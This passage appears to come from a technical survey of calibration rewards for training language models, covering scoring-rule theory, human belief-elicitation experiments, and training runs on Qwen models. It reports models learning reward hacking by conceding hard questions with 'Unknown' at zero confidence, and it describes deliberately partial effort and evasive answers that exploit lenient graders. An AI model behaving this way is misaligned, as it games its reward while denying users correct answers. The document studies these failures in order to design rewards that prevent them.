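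Tan and colleagues also describe a partial version, in which a model that could be right 30% of the time makes a real attempt on only a third of its tries, writes gibberish on the rest, and always states a confidence of 0.1. It is right 10% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and at k = 2 its reward is −0.08, compared with −0.12 for honest effort. They warn that a model might do this on only some questions, and that developers could miss it if overall accuracy rose during training.

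### How large the reward for correctness must be

Damani and colleagues call their combined reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It is the k = 1 case above, and they prove that conceding doesn't increase the expected reward under it. Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is correct. Among answers with confidence stated this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the actual chance that it is correct.

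The proof covers a wider family of rewards. Let a correct answer earn a bonus λ, and subtract a loss S(c, 1) if the answer is correct or S(c, 0) if it is wrong, where S is a proper rule written so that lower is better. Now suppose p rises slightly. The honest model is right slightly more often, and it also states a slightly higher confidence. The change in confidence has no effect to a first approximation, because honest confidence is already at the top of its curve, where the curve is flat. What remains is the difference between being right and being wrong at that confidence:

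rate of change of the honest reward = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Greater accuracy therefore never lowers the reward if and only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. This difference has no upper limit, so for any bonus, some questions are hard enough that conceding gives a higher reward.

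Damani and colleagues summarise the condition as requiring a bounded scoring rule. Boundedness guarantees that some bonus is large enough, but not that a bonus of one point is. For example, twice the Brier score is bounded, but the table shows that it fails with a bonus of one.

### Non-hackable rewards

In RLCR the bonus for a correct answer is the same at every confidence. Tan and colleagues drop that restriction and ask which pairs of functions f and g are safe. They call a reward scheme non-hackable if it has three properties:

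- Interpretability: f(c) rises with c and g(c) falls, so confidence makes a correct answer worth more and a wrong answer cost more.
- Proper scoring: the scheme is strictly proper.
- Best effort: the honest expected reward, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p.

They also define a weak form of non-hackability, which allows ties. The ordinary 0/1 reward is weakly non-hackable because it never gives a worse answer a higher reward than a better one. But it doesn't depend on confidence, so it does nothing to improve calibration.

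Their characterisation theorem reduces the weak form to conditions that a developer can check by hand. When the stated confidence rises slightly from c, the reward for a correct answer, f, must not fall, and the reward for a wrong answer, g, must drop by c/(1 − c) times the rise in f. At c = 0.75 the ratio is 3, so an extra 0.01 for being right must come with an extra 0.03 penalty for being wrong. Honesty is optimal under this rule because a model with exactly a 75% chance of being right gains nothing on average from that trade. A correct answer at the lowest confidence must also earn at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0). If f also rises everywhere, the scheme is non-hackable in the strict sense.

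Whether a model can gain by conceding depends on how f and g compare at zero confidence. As confidence rises, f, the score for a right answer, goes up and g, the score for a wrong answer, goes down, so f − g is smallest at zero confidence. If f is at least as large as g there, it is at least as large at every confidence level. With a Brier weight of k, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. With the log score, f falls to minus infinity as confidence approaches 0, so the condition fails.

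A developer can still use the log score by setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues give the log score a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and add one point for a correct answer. A correct answer then earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence above 1/203, so raising every lower confidence to 1/203 removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

Non-hackable schemes still differ in how heavily they penalize overstated and understated confidence. Tan and colleagues describe a Brier-log hybrid in which an answer given with confidence c earns c if correct and c + ln(1 − c) if wrong. Compared with stating 0.7, a model with a 70% chance of being right lowers its expected reward by 0.13 if it states 0.9, but by only 0.05 if it states 0.5. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. The hybrid doesn't reward a model for understating its confidence, but a model that has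 imperfectly learned its own chances loses less by guessing too low than by guessing too high.

### Averaging over every threshold

Wu and colleagues reach the same reward by averaging a rescaled abstention rule over all thresholds. For each threshold t, a program withholds any answer whose confidence c is below t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a withheld one earns 2t − 1. As before, showing the answer earns more on average than withholding it exactly when p is above t.

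Now average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The program shows the answer at thresholds up to c, which contributes c if the answer is correct and −c if it is wrong. At the higher thresholds it withholds the answer, and the average of 2t − 1 over that range contributes c − c². The totals are

correct: c + (c − c²) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong: −c + (c − c²) = −c².

These are the two halves of RLCR.

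This derivation shows why honesty is optimal. If a model with a 30% chance of being correct states 0.5, the program makes the wrong decision only at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, where it shows an answer that it should have withheld. Showing the answer at threshold t lowers the expected reward by 2(t − 0.3) compared with withholding it, and the total loss over the range is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 misreport. The derivation also shows why a model gains nothing by conceding. A conceded answer has a confidence of 0, so the program withholds it at every threshold. The program also withholds an honest answer at high thresholds, but it shows the answer at low ones, which earns a higher expected reward than withholding it.

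A developer who cares more about some thresholds than others can weight the average accordingly. Wu and colleagues try a weighting that stresses both ends of the scale, where users want either a best guess, however uncertain, or near certainty. It produces a form of the log score that clips confidences to the range from a small limit ε to 1 − ε. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lower limit, so this version doesn't reward conceding. With ε = 0.01, an honest attempt at a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right earns about 0.17 on average, against 0 for conceding.

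Tan and colleagues prove that the two approaches yield essentially the same schemes. Any weighted average over thresholds, with non-negative weights, is at least weakly non-hackable. Conversely, every weakly non-hackable scheme is such an average plus one constant for correct answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. This is because raising c slightly adds one more threshold at which the program shows the answer. In the original abstention rule, showing an answer at threshold c earns 1 if it is right and loses c/(1 − c) if it is wrong, which is the same ratio of reward to penalty that the characterisation theorem requires.

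### Advisers with a stake in the outcome

Economists and computer scientists had studied the same problem in human experts who can influence what they predict. For example, employees who bet on a product's launch date might be able to delay the launch. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) characterised the proper scoring rules that give participants no reason to take actions that harm the organisation asking for the forecasts. Shi and colleagues also found that, with n participants, a mechanism with this property may have to pay on the order of n times as much as one without it. This expense matters little when training a model, because the developer pays nothing extra for larger reward numbers.

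The same problem arises when an adviser can influence the outcome only through advice. In an example from *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), a company asks an expert how likely each of three marketing campaigns is to reach a sales goal. It runs the most promising one and never learns how the others would have done, so the expert's report determines which forecast the company can check. Chen and Kash describe a rule for this case, which they credit to Othman and Sandholm. If the expert gives the chosen campaign a probability p of success, the expert receives 2p − p² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails. This is the RLCR reward, with campaigns in place of answers. It rewards honesty about the chosen campaign, but the expert can misstate the chances of the rejected ones without affecting the payment, provided that the choice stays the same.

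In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if the company uses the Brier score alone, the expert may recommend a bad action. Suppose the best action leads to several outcomes with equal probability, and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. The expert recommends the second action because its outcome can be forecast perfectly. They prove more generally that if a rule always gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward the expert for forecasting that action's expected value to the company, but nothing else about the action. Rewarding accuracy about any other detail, such as how variable the results will be, would tempt the expert towards actions that are easy to predict.

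They describe the safe rules as a sale of shares in the project. The company offers shares at a range of prices, and the expert buys every share priced below what it is worth. For a language model, a share would pay 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Stating a confidence c under RLCR is equivalent to buying 2c shares, at prices spread evenly from 0 to c, for a total of c². If the answer has a 30% chance of being correct and the model states 30%, it buys 0.6 shares for 0.09. Those shares pay 0.18 on average, so the expected profit is 0.09.

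The number of shares a model holds at confidence c is f(c) − g(c), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. Under the Brier score alone, this is 2c − 1, which is negative below a confidence of 0.5, where the model in effect bets against its own answer. If the reward is one point for correctness plus twice the Brier score, the number is 4c − 1, which is negative only below 0.25. Oesterheld and Conitzer prohibit negative holdings, and they extend this ban on "short-selling" to groups of experts.

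A related problem arises when the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating outcomes through their forecasts. In its example, a prediction of high inflation leads people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that training a model with such rules would favour actions that are easy to predict over those the developers want. It proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other so that their scores always add up to zero, which prevents a more predictable outcome from raising everyone's score.

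Questions with known answers are simpler because stating a different confidence doesn't change whether the answer is right, and a program with the reference answer can grade any answer, including ones the model didn't give. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), ordinary proper scoring fails when someone follows the advice and observes only the result of the chosen action. On a multiple-choice test, a developer could avoid this by asking for a probability for every option and scoring them all, so that the model no longer chooses which event it forecasts. Damani and colleagues consider this impractical for open questions, which have too many possible answers to list and score.

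### Why correctness may need extra weight

Equal weights for correctness and the Brier score are enough to make honest effort optimal. Che and colleagues argue that they are not enough for good training, and recommend a larger weight on correctness. They write the reward as α points for a correct answer, minus the Brier score, plus a constant. A small increase in the chance of being correct then raises the expected reward at the rate

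α − 1 + 2c.

With α = 0, which is the Brier score alone, an honest model has c = p and the rate is 2p − 1. The rate is negative when the model has less than an even chance of being right, so training pushes accuracy down on hard questions. With α = 1 the rate is 2p, which is never negative but is only 0.2 at p = 0.1 and 1.8 at p = 0.9. The ordinary 0/1 reward has a rate of 1 on every question, so RLCR gives a model one fifth of the usual incentive to improve on a question it gets right 10% of the time, and almost twice the usual incentive on one it gets right 90% of the time.

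The imbalance can matter because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answers to others. At equal weights, an honest attempt earns p² on average. Suppose an update raises the chance of being right from 0.85 to 0.95 on an easy question and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 on a hard one. Average accuracy falls, but the total reward rises by 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. With α = 2, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The trade may be acceptable, because an answer with a 95% chance of being right is useful even to people with strict thresholds, and the average over thresholds includes that benefit. A developer who mainly wants the model to get better at hard problems would consider it a defect.

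The rate also depends on the model's stated confidence, which may not match its real chance of being correct. If a model states 0 on some type of question, then at α = 1 correct and wrong answers both earn 0, so the reward gives no direct incentive to be right. As long as the model is sometimes right, the Brier term raises its stated confidence, which restores the incentive. If it is never right, the reward gives no incentive to raise either accuracy or confidence, and Che and colleagues identify this as a point where learning can stall. With α above 1, the incentive to be accurate is always positive, because the extra weight adds a fixed reward for correct answers even at zero confidence.

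The argument concerns the speed and direction of learning and doesn't contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues. They trained with equal weights and lost almost no accuracy, so extra weight on correctness is better seen as a safety margin than a requirement. The extra weight doesn't change the best confidence to state, but it makes calibration a smaller part of the total reward, so a model might learn calibration more slowly.

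### What the proofs assume

All of these results assume that the grader is reliable. Tan and colleagues note that grading errors can carry over into the stated confidence. If a program rejects one correct answer in ten because of its wording, the best confidence to state for an answer that is certainly right is 0.9. Accepting answers that should be rejected can bring back the incentive to concede. If a language model does the grading and accepts evasive answers 20% of the time, evasion at a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.04 on average under RLCR. That is more than an honest attempt earns when its chance of being right is below 20%. Extra weight on correctness doesn't help, because accepted evasive answers receive it too. For this reason, Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by a program.

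The theorems also assume a single answer that is either right or wrong, so they don't cover partial credit or essays that mix true and false claims. Even for a short question, it can be unclear what counts as right. If a passage doesn't contain the fact a question asks for, a model could answer "not enough information" with full confidence, or guess with confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave open which of these a reward should encourage. If the grader accepts only the missing fact as correct, truthfully saying that the passage doesn't contain it looks the same as conceding.

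The proofs assume no penalty for effort, but in practice a developer may impose one, for example on long reasoning. If a real attempt loses 0.04 points and "Unknown" loses none, an attempt under RLCR is worthwhile only when p² is above 0.04, so the model scores better by conceding whenever its chance of being correct is below 20%. Doubling the weight on correctness lowers that cutoff to about 4%, which is a further reason for the margin that Che and colleagues recommend.

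Finally, the proofs describe the policy with the highest expected reward and assume that training finds it. Rounding the stated confidence does little harm. Tan and colleagues show that if a model can state only certain values, such as whole percentages, one of the two values on either side of its true chance of being correct is optimal. The learning failures described earlier are a bigger problem, since a non-hackable reward ensures only that a model would earn no less by trying to answer correctly.

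## Experiments with people scored on their stated probabilities

Statisticians designed proper scoring rules for human forecasters, and economists use them in experiments to find out what participants believe. The proofs that these rules reward honest reporting assume that a forecaster wants the highest average score. People paid for their forecasts may also care how much the payments could vary, and some misunderstand how the payments work.

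### Why risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%

A risk-averse person will accept a lower average payment in return for more certainty. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who forecasts whether a project will succeed and receives 100 × (1 − Brier score).

Suppose the analyst believes the project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers.

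Milder risk aversion leads to a smaller shift. If the analyst values each payment at its square root, so that 100 is worth only twice as much as 25, the best report is about 69%. Doubling the payments would not change the best report, because it multiplies the value of every possible payment by the same factor.

Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that risk aversion pulls reports towards 50% under every proper rule that pays the same for both outcomes when the report is 50%. Higher pay can make the distortion larger or smaller, depending on how a person's attitude to risk changes with the amount of money. In their experiment, where participants gave probabilities for rolls of two ten-sided dice, higher payments made the distortion larger. With no payment, the reports were less biased but noisier.

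Armantier and Treich also gave some participants a bonus if the event happened. These participants reported lower probabilities for it, as risk aversion predicts, since a low report pays more if the event doesn't happen and the bonus is lost. Risk aversion doesn't explain why the distortion was larger when the probabilities were harder to work out, because a person who cared only about the payments and their chances would have treated easy and hard calculations alike.

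One response is to correct the reports afterwards, as Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) propose in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*. Researchers first ask each participant about events with known probabilities. If someone reports 65% when the true chance is 75%, the researchers can read a later report of 65% as a belief of 75%. This fails when a person gives the same report for many different beliefs. In the experiment, the 93 participants reported exactly 50% about 15% of the time, when they should have done so 5% of the time. Those answers are a small-scale case of blanket hedging, and no correction can recover the different beliefs behind them.

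### Paying with chances of a prize

Another response is to pay everyone in chances of winning a fixed prize. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) introduced this method. A better score raises the chance of winning, so anyone who wants to win should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. For the same reason, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) doesn't need to assume risk neutrality in contests where forecasters care only about being selected. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) provided encouraging early evidence, finding that people scored this way behaved as if they were risk neutral.

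In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the method on a task with a known right answer. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. Participants had to report this chance, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number on the screen. The chance of winning the $8 prize was 1 minus the report's Brier score.

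All participants read that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned about the payments. In the table, a "false report" is any number other than the one on the screen.

| Information about the payments | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% | Reports moved towards 50% when the true chance was not 50% |
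|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description in words only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Each group had about 60 people. Showing people the exact incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and the additional false reports were mostly shifts towards the centre. Another group didn't see the exact incentives at the start but saw their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

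The payments help explain this. When the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, which lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83% because red is four times as likely as blue. The lower report can still look better to a participant, since it gives up 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. The calculator reduced the errors by showing the overall chance, although many people still misreported. Some wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

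Risk aversion does not seem to be the cause, since participants' separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues suggest that people had trouble combining the two chances, or wanted protection against the less likely outcome even if it lowered their expected winnings. They found a similar effect with the ordinary quadratic score, where showing participants the incentives raised the share of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% when the true chance was not 50%. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the shift towards 50%. Their result supports the original calculations but doesn't show that the effect would recur with new participants.

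A report close to 50% can also be sincere. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that people's stated beliefs can be more concentrated than the known truth, possibly because their actual beliefs are too. Sincere reporting can't easily explain the difference between the groups in the urn experiment, because they saw the same probabilities and differed only in what they knew about the payments.

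The distortion can hide real differences. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of confidence and competition, in which people estimated their chance of coming first in an arithmetic contest. When participants were not given details of the incentives, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women with similar performance. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

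### Hedging between a decision and a belief

People can also use a stated belief as insurance against a bad result elsewhere. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, looked for this in two games. They paid some participants for both their decision in the game and their stated belief, and prevented such insurance for others by paying them for only one of the two, picked at random.

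In the first game, a player could trust a partner, who might then cooperate or exploit them. Players also guessed how many of nine other people would cooperate. A player could hedge by trusting the partner but guessing that few of the nine would cooperate. Players showed no sign of doing this. When both tasks paid, 16 of 30 players chose to trust, compared with 17 of 30 when only one task did, and the average guesses among those players were almost identical (6.13 and 6.18).

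The second game made the insurance obvious. Two players each chose X or Y, and their choices earned money only if they differed. Predictions of the other player's choice could also earn money. Someone who chose X and predicted with full certainty that the other player would choose X earned 16 if the other player chose Y and 15 if the other player chose X. Choosing X and predicting Y earned either 31 or nothing. When both the choice and the prediction paid, 32.5% of 40 players made an insured choice, compared with 16.2% of 74 when only one paid. The difference was borderline statistically significant, but 15 of the 40 explained the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, compared with 2 of the 74. A few understood the trick and expected others to choose X because of it, so they chose Y to profit.

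A reward for correctness minus the Brier score also combines a decision with a stated belief. A right answer at confidence c earns 2c more than a wrong one, so the two payments are equal only at c = 0. A very risk-averse person would therefore move their report towards 0, rather than towards 50% as under the Brier score alone.

### Exams that ask for confidence

Exams add a problem because students choose their answers as well as their confidence. In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill studied scores for students who spread probabilities over the options of a multiple-choice question. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) credits them with showing that, for questions with at least three options, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the correct option. The quadratic score also depends on how the student divides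 the remaining probability among the wrong options. The log score is simpler, but it gives an infinite penalty to a student who assigns the correct option a probability of zero.

In Tony Gardner-Medwin's confidence-based marking, developed at University College London, students choose an answer and one of three confidence levels instead of stating a probability. From the lowest level to the highest, a correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6, so no penalty is infinite.

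| Chance of being right | Expected mark, low confidence | Expected mark, medium confidence | Expected mark, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Low confidence is the best choice when the chance of being right is below 67%, medium between 67% and 80%, and high above 80%. A student never gains by leaving a question blank, since a wrong answer at low confidence loses no marks, or by answering wrongly on purpose. Risk aversion can still distort the choice of level. With a 70% chance of being right, a cautious student might choose low confidence and give up 0.1 marks on average to avoid the possible loss of 2.

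Traditional exams that penalize wrong answers let students only answer or skip each question. With five options and a quarter-point penalty, a blind guess earns zero on average. A student who can rule out one option gains 0.06 points on average by guessing, and one who can rule out two gains 0.17. Some students leave such questions blank anyway, and some groups do so more than others. The economists Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski found that when Chile removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam, a large gap between women and men in skipped questions shrank. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among strong students. The number of questions a student skips under a penalty therefore reflects willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

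### Choosing easy questions in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments usually let entrants choose which questions to answer, so an average Brier score favours those who choose easy ones. Even a forecaster who knows and reports an event's true probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p is 95% and 0.24 when p is 60%. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that a forecaster's expected average quadratic score equals their accuracy plus a constant that depends on how unpredictable the events are. That constant is the same for everyone only if everyone answers the same questions.

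Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 95% and half have a true chance of 60%. An expert answers all of them and reports the true chances. A weaker forecaster answers only the easy half and reports 85%. The other forecasters report 90% on the easy questions and an overconfident 80% on the hard ones.

| Measure | Expert | Weaker forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on answered questions (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.058 |
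| Average improvement over the field (higher is better) | 0.021 | −0.008 |
| Average Brier score with skipped questions filled in at the field's average (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.169 |

The first measure puts the weaker forecaster well ahead, and the other two reverse the order.

The second measure is a relative score, which compares each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, uses a version called the peer score, which is based on the log score. Relative scores remove the benefit of choosing questions that are easy for everyone, but entrants can still gain by choosing questions on which they expect the field to do badly. Entrants do best by answering every question on which they expect to beat the field if the organiser adds up the scores, but only the questions where they expect the largest advantage if the organiser averages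 them.

The third measure imputes a score for each skipped question. Imputing the field's average gives below-average forecasters a reason to skip everything. A harsher choice is to impute 0.25, the Brier score of a 50% forecast. Skipping then never has a better expected score than answering honestly, because an honest forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25.

Difficulty adjustment uses all the scores together to estimate each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of language models and people, adopted this approach in 2025. The method can compare forecasters who answered different questions, as long as enough of the questions overlap. It assumes that a question is about equally hard for everyone, so a specialist who answers only questions in one field may appear more skilled overall than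 they are.

### Which findings apply to trained models

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it favours the analyst's honest report, which averages 81.25, over a certain 75. Training this way gives a model no incentive to understate its confidence to reduce risk. A developer could reintroduce the problem by transforming the score before training. For example, if the reward were the square root of the analyst's payment, the best report for a belief of 75% would be 69%, for a model as well as for a person.

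Rewarding one task chosen at random wouldn't stop a model from conceding hard questions. If training rewarded either correctness or the Brier score with equal probability, the average reward would be half their sum, so the policies that are best under the sum would still be best.

A small misreport lowers a model's reward only slightly, just as it lowers a person's chance of a prize only slightly. People misreported after they saw the payments, whereas a model can learn from rewards that are never described to it. The closest parallel to the experiment is a question that states its scoring rule, as Kalai and colleagues propose, because the model then has to interpret the rule. The urn experiment is a good reason to compare a model's answers with and without the rule's numbers, but it isn't evidence that models react as people do.

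If a model's reward is its average score on the questions it answers, declining the hard ones raises that average, so the incentive to choose easy questions doesn't depend on psychology. A ternary reward avoids this incentive because declined questions count towards the average too.

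## Training experiments where models give up on hard questions

Experiments have found that some models learn to give up on hard questions when they are rewarded for it. In other experiments, no model learned to give up despite the reward, or models gradually began giving up without being rewarded for it.

### A task that offers the exploit

Damani and colleagues built an artificial prediction task in which five options have hidden probabilities. The model sees between zero and five past draws, then predicts the next one and states its confidence. The prompt also says that the model may answer −1, which is never correct, with confidence 0 if it is really unsure. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 of these problems. Both versions earned a point for a correct answer, but one reward subtracted the Brier score and the other added the log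 score.

The Brier version predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. The log version quickly learned to answer −1 with confidence 0 on nearly every problem. Its accuracy, Brier score and ECE were all 0.

The log reward encouraged this collapse because an honest attempt scores better on average than conceding only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. If all sets of hidden probabilities are equally likely, even five identical draws give that option only a (5 + 1)/(5 + 5) = 60% chance of coming next, so conceding is the best policy on every problem. On the same assumption, the best possible accuracy is about 33%, so the Brier version had little room to improve. The result confirms the theory under favourable conditions, since the prompt suggested the exploit.

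### Calibration as the whole reward

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues took a model they had trained for correctness on HotpotQA, where it scored 63.0%, and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. It also scored zero on six other datasets that were not used in training.

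Tan and colleagues found the same with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on four datasets. They tried the Brier score alone and the log score alone, and accuracy ended below 0.1% in all eight runs. By the end of training, the model gave responses such as "Unknown" with confidence 0. The ECE was about 0.005, mostly because the scoring program converted a stated 0% to 1/202.

Conceding every question is the best policy under either of these rewards. The harder case is a reward that also gives a point for correctness but weights calibration too heavily.

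### Conceding some questions and answering others

Tan and colleagues tested this case on HotpotQA-Modified, which they adapted from a dataset by Damani and colleagues. Each question normally comes with ten passages, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Tan and colleagues removed two passages from every question. Easy questions kept both useful passages, medium ones kept one, and hard ones kept neither, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The researchers told the model in the prompt that its score depended on correctness and confidence, but didn't give the formula or mention conceding.

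| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

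These results are for Qwen 2.5 (3B), and the last three columns combine all difficulty levels. Compared with training for correctness alone, the double-weighted Brier reward lowered accuracy by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The log reward lowered it by 68%, 85% and 90%. Equal weights had almost no effect on accuracy.

All three confidence measures improve as the model gives up on more questions. A developer who looked only at those columns would choose the log reward, which produced a model that is right less than 10% of the time. Comparing accuracy before and after reinforcement learning wouldn't reveal the problem with the double-weighted reward either, because the share of all questions answered correctly rose slightly, from 27.9% to 28.6%. The loss becomes clear only when compared with the 42.0% that the same model reached when trained for correctness.

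The published averages also show that giving up on questions increased the reward. The model trained with the double-weighted rule scored 0.049 per question under that rule. The model trained with equal weights would have scored only 0.009 under the same rule, despite being right far more often. The double-weighted model scored slightly lower on easy questions, but its gains on medium and hard ones outweighed that loss. This is reward hacking, since the behaviour raised the reward and left users with fewer correct answers.

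A different model, Qwen 3 (4B), gave milder results on the same dataset. The double-weighted reward lowered its accuracy by 3% on easy questions, 26% on medium ones and 35% on hard ones. For this model, Tan and colleagues also had two other language models judge whether each response was an attempt or an abstention. (The reward counted abstentions as wrong.)

| Qwen 3 (4B) | Abstained, easy | Abstained, medium | Abstained, hard | Accuracy, all |
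|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 12% | 27% | 31% |
| Correctness only | 0% | 2% | 6% | 44% |
| Correctness − Brier | 1% | 12% | 25% | 42% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 3% | 32% | 53% | 37% |
| Correctness + log score | 7% | 45% | 66% | 33% |

These rates come from one judge. The other counted more abstentions, but the pattern was the same. Most of the abstentions were statements that the question couldn't be answered from the information available, which is often true when the useful passages are missing. Even so, the model trained for correctness answered 21% of the hard questions correctly, compared with only 14% for the model trained with the double-weighted reward.

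### Why the exploit appears in some datasets

The same rewards had very different effects elsewhere. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of mathematics problems, and the original HotpotQA keeps all ten passages.

| Model and dataset | Correctness only | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), BigMath | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), HotpotQA | 66% | 65% | 65% |
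| Qwen 2.5 (3B), HotpotQA-Modified | 42% | 29% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), DeepMath | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 (4B), HotpotQA-Modified | 44% | 37% | 33% |

Each entry is accuracy over the whole test set. An honest attempt earns more reward on average than conceding when its chance of being right is above 50% under the double-weighted reward, or about 65% under the log reward. The exploit emerged where the model could get only 42–44% of questions right, and it had little effect where the model could get about two thirds right. Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath also fits this pattern, reaching 79% accuracy with the log reward and abstaining on fewer than 1% of questions.

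But the reward applies to each question separately, so a model could give up on only the hard ones. On the hard third of BigMath, Qwen 2.5 (3B) was right only 32% of the time. It kept answering these questions, even though it lost 0.10 per question under the double-weighted rule and would have lost nothing by answering "Unknown". Perhaps giving up more often in general would have lowered its reward on the other two thirds of the dataset, and the model never learned to give up only on hard problems. HotpotQA-Modified may make it easier to learn when to give up, because a missing passage is a visible sign of difficulty.

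DeepMath's difficulty labels poorly predict which problems this model can solve. When trained for correctness, it solved 53% of the easy problems, 39% of the medium ones and 42% of the hard ones. With so little difference between the levels, the model learned to give up on all the problems. Giving up on everything earns about 0, which is better than the −0.04 that the equal-weights model would have averaged on DeepMath under the double-weighted rule. But a model trained with another reward from the same experiment would have averaged 0.13 on the easy problems, so attempting those and giving up on the rest would have earned more than giving up on everything. Giving up on the hard problems was therefore reward hacking, while giving up on the easy ones too was a learning failure.

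Damani and colleagues found no sign of the exploit when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the log reward on their own version of HotpotQA. The model had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. They suggest that the exploit depends on the data and model size.

The experiment with Qwen2.5-7B rules out a general collapse, but it may have missed selective conceding, in which a model gives up only on some questions. Two thirds of the training questions were missing one or both useful passages, while the test questions all had both. A model that had learned to give up when passages were missing would have had little reason to do so on the test. Results for Qwen 3 (4B) suggest that such a test could miss a large effect. With the log reward, the model lost only 4 percentage points on questions with both passages, but 17 points on questions with one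 passage and 11 on questions with none.

### "Unknown" answers that the reward did not pay for

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B to forecast world events. They used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They compared three rewards on 207 held-out questions. With the "only Brier score" reward, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. When they added a point for correctness, the share fell to about 4%.

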